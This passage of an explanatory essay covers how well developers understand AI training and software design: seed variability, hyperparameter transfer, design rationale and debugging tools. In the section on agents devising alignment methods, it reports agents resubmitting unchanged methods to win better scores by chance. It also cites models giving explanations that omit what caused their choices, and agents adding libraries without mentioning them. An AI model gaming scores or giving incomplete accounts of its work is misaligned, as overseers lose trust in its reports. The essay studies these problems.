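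When one input affects another, Gao and Zhao apply this comparison to the part of each input that does not come from the others. Their abstract example works like a light that is on when its two switches are in the same position. Records that show every combination of positions equally often could come from either of two arrangements. If the switches are separate, flipping either one always changes the light, so both have an index of 1. If a hidden linkage flips the second switch whenever someone flips the first, flipping the first never changes the light, so its index is 0, while the second still has an index of 1.

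The analyst therefore has to know or assume which inputs affect which. Gao and Zhao point out that even then, without further assumptions, data usually narrow the answer only to a range. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves a direct link between Sobol' indices and a similar causal measure, but only for independent inputs.

### Which training settings matter?

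AI developers face the same problem when they choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training a model. In 2014, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown applied the variance split, also called functional ANOVA, to hyperparameters. They took results from training runs that an automatic search had already done, fitted a surrogate that predicted performance from the settings, and calculated how much of the variance came from each hyperparameter and each interaction. Even when there were many hyperparameters, a few accounted for most of the variance.

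An invented example shows why developers should be careful with such results. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and weight decay discourages large weights. The table gives the trained model's accuracy, ignoring variation between runs with different random seeds.

| Learning rate | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86% | 90% |
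| 0.01 | 90% | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When every combination is weighted equally, the learning rate alone accounts for 99.8% of the variance, but almost all of that variance comes from a learning rate of 1, at which training fails. Without that row, the learning rate and weight decay each account for half the variance.

HyperSHAP, which Marcel Wever and colleagues proposed in 2025, can address this by dividing up the improvement over a default setting instead of the variance. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among cooperating players. Suppose the default is a learning rate of 0.001 without weight decay. Choosing the best value of either hyperparameter alone adds 4 percentage points, and choosing both adds 8, so each gets credit for 4. The bottom row of the table doesn't affect this credit because nobody would choose it, but it is the most important row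 for a developer who wants to know which setting could ruin a training run.

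## What does sensitivity to random seeds and settings show about our understanding of AI training?

The accuracies in the last table don't account for one more choice, the random seed. This number fixes the random choices in a training run, and developers usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another. If a different seed would have given a noticeably different model, knowing every hyperparameter is not enough to explain why a model turned out as it did.

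### Where the randomness comes from

A training program first fills the network's weights with small random numbers, then shuffles the training data. Some methods add more randomness. In reinforcement learning, for example, a language model writes answers by random sampling, and training raises the probability of the kinds of answer that earned a high reward. Even two runs with the same seed may differ slightly, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round the totals differently.

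*The FID Lottery* (2026) separates these sources for an image generator, using a score that compares generated pictures with real ones. The score's standard deviation between runs was 0.44 when all the random choices varied. Varying only the noise added during training gave 0.34, only the starting weights 0.29, and only the data order 0.22. A control with 24 runs on one seed showed that rounding differences were not the main cause. The variances for the three sources are about 59%, 45% and 25% of the total variance. These add up to more than 100%, as total Sobol' indices do when inputs interact.

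*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports even greater overlap in a language model with 300 million weights. Over five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Removing either source of randomness hardly reduced the spread.

An experiment by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, suggests why training is sensitive to random seeds. They copied a partly trained network, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. If they made the change early enough, the copies became distinctly different networks, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Each training step starts from the weights left by the step before, so a small difference can grow. The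 two networks could still perform about equally well, so we need to know which differences between runs matter to the people who use the models.

### Two early warnings

In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. Anyone comparing two algorithms with five runs each could therefore have mistaken chance variation for a difference between the algorithms.

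In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported that image classifiers that differed only in their seed scored almost the same on the standard test, but differed much more on stress tests, such as pictures that were pixelated or had altered contrast. They called this problem underspecification. Many different models can do about equally well on the training data and the standard test, and the seed helps determine which one the developer gets.

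### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs for a modern type of language model. It contains fifty runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the program shuffled the data into batches.

Average accuracy was similar across seeds at every size, except that two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and ended with much lower accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that statistics of these runs' weights began to look abnormal long before accuracy fell. But they could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until it had completed about 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation.

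The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the questions. Two models with the same average score could therefore differ on more than a third of their answers.

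Results can depend on the random seed even in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order stayed the same, but a few measures were fairly stable.

### Abilities that some runs learn and others do not

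An average can also hide two separate groups of runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs did well, others did badly, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But once models were big enough to learn the task at all, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

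They found a similar split in grammar when they trained models to turn statements into questions. The question examples fitted two rules equally well, so this is a clear case of underspecification. Given "my unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule produces "does my unicorn that can sing move?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "can my unicorn that sing does move?" In one setting with 80 seeds, most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, but some never did.

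To limit the compute needed to study a larger model, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored roughly 25% or better.

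Early luck can also persist through later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with seven pretraining seeds, each followed by fourteen fine-tuning runs on narrower data. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the final models generalised. The researchers then combined ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders. The best original run's weights averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged only 0.18 with other weights. Success seemed to depend on the combination, although the researchers tried each combination only once.

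### Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through a problem before answering. The results can vary because training is random, or because the finished model samples its answers at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the variation from sampling by testing each of nine finished models 20 times. The standard deviation was 5 to 15 percentage points. This variation was a particular problem on two mathematics tests that had only 30 and 40 questions.

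Much of this variation comes from having so few questions. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 30 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 percentage points. Averaging the scores from ten repeats of the test reduces this to 2.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that, on one of the short tests, the gains reported for several small models trained with reinforcement learning were within the range of scores the original model got when tested repeatedly.

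Averaging more tests of one model does not show what would happen if someone trained it again. Several newer papers also repeat the training, for visual reasoning (*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026)), programming (*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026)), machine learning tasks with tools (*MLToolBench* (2026)) and answering questions with a search engine (*SD-Search* (2026)).

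| Task | Parameters | Training runs per method or setting | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 9 billion | 3 | 0.3 points |
| Programming | 32 billion | 3 | up to 0.5 points |
| Programming | 7 billion | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| Tool use | 35 billion | 3 | 1.0 point |
| Search | 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 points |

Some of these reassuring figures are averages over many benchmarks, which hides variation on each one. On a single 125-question test, the standard deviation for search was 2.2 to 2.8 points. The runs also started from pretrained models, so the figures don't measure variation between pretraining seeds.

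The more results vary between seeds, the more runs a researcher needs to compare two methods. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d requires about 16 × (s/d)² runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about four runs per method if s is 1 point, and about 100 if s is 5 points.

How much results vary between seeds depends on what researchers measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Over three runs that rewarded accuracy, the measure was +0.046, -0.070 and +0.110, so the direction of the effect depended on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, without reinforcement learning, to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training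 recipes they compared, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek.

### Do settings carry over from small models to large ones?

Trying many learning rates on the largest models would take too much compute, so developers find a good rate on a small model and transfer it to the large one. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of neurons in a layer. Each neuron adds up signals from the whole layer before it. If that layer doubles in width and every weight changes by the same amount in a helpful direction, the neuron's total changes twice as much.

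Maximal update parametrization (μP) compensates by dividing the learning rate for these weights by the factor by which the width grows. When the width grows sixfold, from 128 to 768, a rate of 0.0028 becomes 0.0028/6, or about 0.00047. μP also adjusts the size of the starting weights. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), μP's inventors tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

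Transfer has limits. The same paper notes that the best batch size and training length may not transfer. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) used μP to transfer a learning rate from a 12-layer image model to larger ones and to a different dataset. It worked as well as a rival method on three models of similar depth, but a deeper model learned too little, perhaps because the rate was too high for its deepest part.

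Researchers also disagree about why μP works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate settles at a constant as width grows, but only for linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the method's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training, and that weight decay then keeps the changes comparable across widths. They argue that μP acts mainly like a warm-up, a period of lower learning rates at the start of training. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also finds that transfer works well even though the assumptions fail.

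So developers had a useful rule but a doubtful explanation of why it worked. The explanation matters when they change something else. Someone who trusted it might think it safe to change how weight decay scales with width, and could lose the transfer.

### Does instability mean shallow understanding?

On the interventionist account, people understand why a training run succeeded if they can say what would have made it fail. Suppose two runs share every setting that developers can describe, but only one learns the correct grammatical rule. The difference must then depend on something about the starting weights and the data order that nobody can identify.

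If the seed had been 5 instead of 4, one of the failed 410-million-parameter runs would have succeeded, so in one sense the seed explains the failure. But researchers know this only because they ran both seeds, and it doesn't help them predict what seed 10 would do, since seed 5 has no more in common with seed 6 than with seed 900. The explanation covers only one case, like one of Mira's memorised rows about the heated room.

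A better reply is that training is like throwing dice. We can know that a fair die shows a six one time in six, and that loading it changes the odds, without being able to predict a throw. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues could not predict which seeds would succeed, but they could say how the share of successes changed with more multiple-choice questions or a larger model. Explanations of rates and averages can therefore hold even when individual runs are unpredictable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for example, an extra stage of training on artificial data changed the results of 3-billion-parameter models in the same direction on every category of task, for all three seeds.

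The dice reply doesn't defend an explanation of why one particular model learned the wrong rule, and developers usually release one model, not a whole distribution. The reply also depends on someone having measured the odds. Researchers have measured them for small models, using 80 to 250 runs per setting, but nobody could afford that many runs for the largest models. If one run in five fails, as happened at 410 million parameters, a set of three runs will include no failures about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

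Another reply is that chaotic systems can be unpredictable even when we know exactly how they work. Programmers know the rule for every training step, just as physicists know the laws governing a double pendulum. Unpredictability therefore doesn't undermine the explanation of why runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues used that explanation to answer some what-if questions, finding, for example, that a longer warm-up makes runs diverge less. But the explanation does not show which small differences lead to the correct grammatical rule.

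Developers can study a finished model without knowing why training produced it. They can change its inputs or internal activity and see what happens, as Thompson and Layzell did with their evolved circuit. What they learn explains that model's behaviour, but it may not apply to the model's replacement. When a team retrains a model from scratch to fix one fault, the random choices in training also change, and many answers unrelated to the fault may change as a result. To learn what the fix itself did, the team needs several training runs with it and several without.

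Instability therefore shows that we understand individual runs only shallowly, but some averages across runs much better. Stable results do not prove that we understand training deeply, since μP worked reliably even though its usual explanation was doubtful.

### When AI agents devise the training method

Developers choose most training methods themselves, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave that job to AI agents. For each of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each method could run for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents saw the scores, shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. A method scored 100% if it closed the whole gap between the original model's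 results and perfect results on several benchmarks.

To find out what mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy with some options forbidden:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers from public data | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers from any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

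In the third row, the agents could also train the model to give outputs similar to those of an unchanged copy of itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data. This is plausible because neither search limited to imitation came close to the other two, although each tried at least 150 methods. But they did not test the unchanged copy with public data only, so we can't tell whether freedom over the data helps once the better objective is available. They also ran each of these searches only once. When they removed parts of the agents' research set-up, such as the shared forum, repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than the apparent effects of the removals.

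Some agents tried to exploit this randomness. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

The winning methods worked well in new settings. For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all of the audits where another AI model invented new conversations to provoke the fault. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents tried to improve the score on only one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, their best method scored 70.9% on that test but -11.9% and 2.0% on two related ones.

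The retrained models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the safeguard against lost abilities because it used too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

These experiments give better evidence of where the methods work than of why they work. For deception, the best method included pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The agent wrote that the pairs would teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it was told. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the model without the pairs, so a developer who wanted to simplify the method by removing them would first have to run that test, with more than one seed.

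## Why was it built this way and not another?

The agent that devised the deception method wrote down a reason for including the pairs of prompts. Before removing them, a developer would need to know what they do to the trained model, and might also ask why the agent chose them over the alternatives. The two answers can differ, because a part may not have the effect its designer chose it for.

### Why this rather than that

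A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than bakeries, but not why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes the theory philosophers built on such cases. Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?" P is what happened, and X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind.

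Peter Lipton added a test for good answers, the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. If a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay, the cigarette explains why that barn burned and others did not. Oxygen and dry hay were also causes of the fire, but they don't explain the difference, because barns that don't burn contain them too.

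González Barman and van Eck apply the idea to an exploding phone. Suppose Ana's Samsung phone explodes, but her Samsung laptop and her iPhone are fine. If she asks why the phone exploded rather than the laptop, a short circuit in the phone is a good answer, but poor safety checks at Samsung are not if the same checks covered both products. The poor checks may be a good answer if she asks why the Samsung phone exploded rather than the iPhone. The short circuit is also a difference between the two phones, but a manager who wants to prevent more explosions would learn more from the answer about checks.

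Engineers can also compare a broken product with its design, the design with a better one, or normal conditions with those in which the product failed. In the Galaxy Note 7, a rough weld would depart from the design, whereas a battery pocket with no spare room would be a fault in the design itself.

Miller restates Lipton's condition in terms of structural equations. One of the examples is a program that identifies small creatures from their features:

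| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose a program labels a picture a bee. The creature's six legs are one cause of that answer, because the program would have answered differently if there had been eight. But the six legs don't explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", since flies have six legs too. Miller answers that question by pairing each feature that differs with the value it would need for a fly. The creature has a stinger instead of none, and four wings instead of two. Miller treats questions about two actual cases similarly, such as why a model gave one answer before an update and another after it.

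Following Lipton, Miller points out that someone who knows only the number of wings can still give the satisfactory answer that it's a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings. Someone who wanted to change the result would need to know more. The program answers "unknown" for any combination of features it doesn't recognise, so removing two wings and leaving the stinger would not produce "fly".

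### Explaining a behaviour and explaining a choice

The heated room falls to 15 °C on the coldest nights because its heater can deliver only 2,000 W. This explains the room's behaviour, but not why the builder fitted a 2,000 W heater rather than a 2,500 W one.

Suppose the builder chose the smaller heater because the wiring can safely carry only 10 amps, which at 230 volts allows 2,300 W. A 2,500 W heater would keep the room at 20 °C, as the formula for the room's temperature predicts, but it would draw 10.9 amps and might overheat the wiring. A landlord who knows the builder's reason knows that the larger heater would exceed the wiring's limit, and that this limit would no longer apply if an electrician replaced the wiring. On Ariane 5, the alignment program kept running after lift-off for a reason that had applied only to Ariane 4.

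In principle, the landlord could discover the limit without the builder's help by asking what a larger heater would do to every other part of the house. But knowing the reason makes it much easier to pick the right what-if question. Some companies look for reasons by asking "why?" up to five times in a row, a technique that Toyota popularised in the 1950s. Asking why the room is cold leads to the heater, and asking why the room has that heater leads to the wiring.

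However, designers' reasons cover only the effects they had in mind. The draughty windows kept the walls dry, but nobody chose them for that purpose, so the landlord could not have predicted the damp even from a perfect record of the builder's reasons.

### How designers record their reasons

A design rationale is the recorded reasons for choosing one design over its alternatives. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, in which people record a question, the answers that someone has proposed, and the arguments for and against each answer. About twenty years later, Allan MacLean and colleagues developed Questions, Options and Criteria, which judges every option against the same criteria. For the question "How powerful should the heater be?", the builder's record might look like this:

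| Option | Keeps the room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside | Safe with the existing wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 W | No | Yes |
| 2,000 W | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 W | Yes | No |

The reason for a design choice depends on which rejected option it is compared with. The builder chose 2,000 W over 1,500 W for warmth and over 2,500 W for safety. Someone who found only the note "2,000 W is best for this room" could not tell which of these reasons a change would affect.

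Many software teams now use architecture decision records, which are short documents that cover what a team decided, why, and what it decided against. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, credits them to Michael Nygard, who described them in 2011. The example below adapts a case from *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), with some invented details. It is about a program that sends messages to customers' servers and tries again when a server is down.

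| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Wait longer after each failed delivery |
| Status | Accepted |
| Context | If every message retries after the same fixed delay, a server that has just recovered receives all of them at once and may fail again. |
| Decision | Wait about 1 second after the first failure, then double the wait each time. Vary each wait at random. |
| Rejected | A fixed delay, for the reason above. A separate delivery queue, because the team would have to run another service. |
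| Consequences | After ten failures, a message will be about 17 minutes late. |

Without this record, a maintainer might see the random waits as needless complexity and replace them with a fixed delay. Tests that send one message at a time would still pass.

### Why so few records survive

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, cite a survey in which developers said they neglected design rationale because they were unaware of it, lacked time or money, or had no suitable tool. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a large study of open-source projects in which many began a collection of decision records but a significant share soon abandoned it. It probably doesn't help that the benefit of writing a record usually goes to somebody else years later.

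Even when people write documentation, they may leave out the most important decisions. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, observed in the 1980s that programmers tend to write documentation near the end of a project, when they know the system so well that its main decisions seem too obvious to mention. Instead they record minor details they might forget, which helps colleagues who already know the system but not newcomers. They also tend to record facts in the order they thought of them, which makes it hard for others to find a fact or notice that one is missing.

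A more basic difficulty is that designers may have no orderly reasoning to record. Parnas and Clements argued that nobody derives a program step by step from its requirements, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts only after they have started, and people bring favourite ideas from earlier projects.

Parnas and Clements advised designers to fake a rational process by writing the documents they would have produced if they had worked rationally, and correcting them whenever they discover a mistake. They compared this to mathematics, where the published proof is usually much simpler than the one its author first found. Readers want to know why the theorem is true, and don't need to know how it was discovered. As evidence that such documents are worth the effort, they described a requirements document they had helped write for an aircraft's software.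 Years after the software entered service, testers were still using the document to choose their tests after each change.

This could easily become a way of inventing respectable reasons for arbitrary choices. To guard against that, Parnas and Clements recorded every alternative they had considered and why they rejected it. When they had chosen something, such as the value of a constant, only "because it works", they wrote that down so that future maintainers wouldn't imagine a deeper reason.

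I think maintainers usually need a sound justification of the design more than a history of how it came about. If the wiring can't carry 2,500 W, the landlord needs to know that, even if the builder chose the smaller heater because it was on sale and only checked the wiring afterwards. The history matters when the justification is incomplete, because the real reason for the design may be a constraint that nobody wrote down.

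### Asking a program why

In *Designing the Whyline* (2004), Ko and Myers described a tool that let programmers ask why-questions about a running program in Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds. They had found that 68% of the questions programmers asked after a failure were about why something *didn't* happen. Ordinary debugging tools handled such questions badly, because programmers had to guess which code was responsible before they could inspect it.

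In one session, a programmer called Ellen in the paper was making a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac-Man to shrink when a ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size. She chose the question of why Pac-Man didn't resize from a menu of things that could have happened. The Whyline worked backwards from the command that had not run and displayed the events that had prevented it. Ellen had been about to look for a bug, but there was none, because her own code stopped Pac-Man from shrinking after he ate the big dot, and he had already eaten it.

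Ko and Myers compared five people who used the Whyline with four from an earlier study who worked without it. Each had 90 minutes to build the game. The Whyline users completed an average of 3.2 of its six tasks, and the others completed 2.25. In six debugging situations that arose in both groups, the Whyline users were faster by an average factor of 7.8. The groups were small, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions. It helped with none of the first user's three questions but with all five of the last user's.

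Ko and Myers later built a version for the programming language Java and tested it more carefully, as described in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*. This version records a run of the program, and the user then clicks on something on the screen and picks a question about it. Twenty master's students looked for the causes of two real bugs in an unfamiliar program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline, and the other half used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at lines the user chooses. Everyone had 30 minutes for each bug.

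| Bug | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the conventional debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A list omits an item that shares its name with another | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ko and Myers concluded that the Whyline helped people find faulty code but often did not help them understand what was wrong with it, because the tool had no information about what the program was meant to do. In the second bug, the program collected names in a set, which keeps only one copy of each, so the second item with the same name disappeared. A programmer could use the Whyline to trace the missing item to the set, but not to learn why somebody had used a set rather than a list. If that person had wanted to stop the same item from appearing twice, switching to a list would restore the missing item but also bring back the duplicates.

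### When a model chose the design

A person who chose a set can sometimes remember why. If an AI agent chose it, there may be nobody to ask. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, point out that coding agents pick frameworks, databases and login systems within seconds, usually without leaving a record of why. They illustrate this with three customer-service chatbots that Claude Code built from different prompts:

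| What the prompt asked for | Framework | Database | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | Express | None | 141 |
| Answers in a fixed data format | Express | None | 472 |
| An agent that can use three tools | Express | SQLite | 827 |

Konrad and colleagues describe these as the same task in different words, which seems too loose, because the prompts asked for different features. But the comparison does show which choices the prompts can explain. The difference in the prompts plausibly explains why the last chatbot has a database and the first does not. It can't explain why the last chatbot uses Express rather than another framework, because all three use Express. Konrad and colleagues suggest that agents fall back on patterns in their training data unless developers give them explicit rules. If so, an accurate decision record might give the reason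 for using Express as "because it is common", which is similar to "because it works".

People may not notice that the agent made a choice. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a login system. The agent may add a third-party password library without mentioning it in its reply, and the developer may learn of it only from a security audit.

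Developers can ask the agent for its reasons, but the reason it gives may not be what drove the choice. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote explanations that did not mention the pattern. This shows that a sensible-sounding explanation can omit what caused the choice. It doesn't show how often today's coding agents do the same, because the study tested older models on multiple-choice questions, not software design.

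A team can test a stated reason by intervening on it. Suppose an agent says it chose SQLite, which suits small systems, because the product will have only a few users. The team can rerun the original task twenty times with ten expected users and twenty times with a million, changing nothing else. If the agent chooses SQLite equally often in both cases, the number of users probably was not the reason for the choice.

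The stated reason may still justify the choice, and the team can check separately whether SQLite can handle the expected load. But the real reason could matter later. Perhaps the agent chose SQLite because it had read in a file that the customer does not allow separate database servers. A maintainer who trusted the stated reason might install one when the number of users grew, and break a rule that the agent had followed but not mentioned.

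### Recovering the reasons afterwards

If nobody recorded the reasons for a design decision, a team might ask another model to work them out. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 design decisions discussed on Stack Overflow and GitHub. The models, which included GPT-4, produced 63% to 72% of the arguments that human experts had given. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts', but most of the rest were helpful, and very few were potentially misleading.

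That is a good result for someone who wants to know the arguments for a design. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why a particular team chose it, because the experts never mentioned most of the arguments on the list, and nothing marks the ones they did mention.

These models could read a description of the problem, but in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave newer models only a commit, which is a recorded change to the code with a short message. The 30 commits came from three open-source projects whose developers had documented the decisions elsewhere. All four models did well on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. But when one of the researchers read the answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, he or she found that many described what had changed but not why. For one commit, its answer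 listed three changes to how the Cassandra database writes its log but left out their purpose, which was to make the log faster.

Showing the model examples of good records made its answers shorter but did not supply the missing reasons. Karan and colleagues expect this problem to persist as models improve, because the reason for a change is usually in a discussion or design document rather than in the commit. A better model may guess more accurately, but if two reasons would have led to the same code, no one can tell from the code alone which was the real reason.

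### Intent debt

Storey uses the term "intent debt" for the absence or loss of explicit goals, constraints and reasons to guide how a system changes. It differs from technical debt, which consists of problems in the code, and from cognitive debt, which is the loss of a team's shared understanding. Others use "comprehension debt" for something close to cognitive debt. A system can have tidy code and still carry a lot of intent debt. For example, a team may gradually forget a privacy rule that only two people knew, and an agent may then write otherwise correct code that breaks the rule.

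Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products with the help of AI. By the eighth week, one team could hardly change anything without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey advises teams to record the intent behind a decision when they make it, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

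With AI agents, much of this recording can be automatic. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution* describes a system that saves each working session with an agent and links it to the resulting commit. In its example, an engineer interrupts the agent to forbid fixed delays, and nobody writes documentation. Days later, a colleague asks why the program doesn't use a delivery queue, and the system assembles an answer from the saved conversation. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such records can also preserve the edits an agent tried and the test results. These records are better evidence than a reason the agent gives a month later, because they show what the agent had read and which alternatives failed. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that a history of prompts and commits can help determine agents' motivations for all their decisions.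 That seems too optimistic, because an agent's written explanations could be as incomplete in a saved session as anywhere else.

Records also go out of date. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes preparing a tool for a course one evening with AI assistance. The work produced more than 20 commits, including one that gave each student team its own database, but Storey recorded none of the decisions. The next day, an AI program that compares recent commits with the project's records reported that the separate databases contradicted an earlier decision record, still marked "Accepted". A new colleague who relied on that record would have believed the opposite of what the code did. Outdated records can also mislead AI agents, which now use decision records as memory between sessions, according to architects quoted in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026).

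Storey's program prompts developers to write down, in their own words, what they decided, why, and what else they considered. Storey wrote that separate databases were a stopgap to save time and that one shared database should replace them later. No one could have inferred this from the code, which looks the same whether the arrangement is temporary or permanent. Storey found writing the records tedious but found them useful when returning to the project weeks later. Storey has not yet tested whether records people write themselves lead to better understanding than records AI writes.

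Storey also recommends tests that capture the purpose of a design as well as its behaviour. For the program that retries failed messages, a team could simulate 1,000 messages failing together and check that no more than 50 retry in the same second once the waits have grown long. If a person or an agent later restores the fixed delay, all 1,000 will retry at once and the test will fail. The team can name the test after the reason for the design, which is that a server that has just recovered must not receive every message at once.

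## Can code that nobody understands be changed safely?

A team has to know what the random waits are for before it can write a test that protects them. Often nobody knows why code is the way it is. Programmers have long had to change such code anyway, with methods that rely more on checking the code's behaviour than on understanding the code. AI has made several of these checks take much less effort, and some engineers now hope that checking can replace understanding.

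### Recording what the code does

The best-known method comes from the programmer Michael Feathers, who wrote a book on legacy code, meaning old code that people are afraid to change. The method's main tool is the characterization test, which records what the code does now, whether or not that is what it should do.

Suppose a shop sells grain at £2 a kilogram, and its old program takes 10% off any order of more than 10 kg. The programmers don't know this rule because it sits in the middle of a long function. They could combine the recipe that Feathers gives in *Characterization Testing* with the wider sequence in MOOC.fi's *Chapter 4*, part of an online programming course:

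1. Find the code to change, and a nearby place where a test can observe its effects.
2. Remove anything that gets in the way of testing. If the function reads prices from a live database, for example, give it fixed prices during the test.
3. Write a test that must fail, such as one that expects a 20 kg order to cost £0.
4. Run it and read the error message, which reports that the order actually cost £36.
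5. Replace £0 with £36, so that the test passes.
6. Repeat with other orders until the tests cover the behaviour that the change might affect.
7. Change the code and run all the tests again.

Feathers says the second step is usually the hardest. The other steps need very little knowledge of the code, and Feathers admits that copying the answer into the test feels like cheating. But the tests now fail as soon as a change alters any of the recorded results. Feathers (2002) describes the aim as knowing that you are making changes one at a time, which is also what an experimenter wants from an intervention.

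The tests can also reveal surprising behaviour. Here a 10 kg order costs £20 and an 11 kg order costs £19.80. This might be a mistake, or the shop might want to encourage larger orders, and it's impossible to tell which from the code. Feathers advises keeping the test unless somebody decides that the behaviour is a bug. Early in Feathers's career, users complained about a bug fix because they had come to depend on the bug.

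### An order of 10.5 kg

The programmers record four orders, of 5, 10, 11 and 20 kg. Someone then tidies up the function and rewrites the rule "more than 10 kg" as "at least 11 kg", and all four tests still pass.

| Order | Old code | Rewritten code | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
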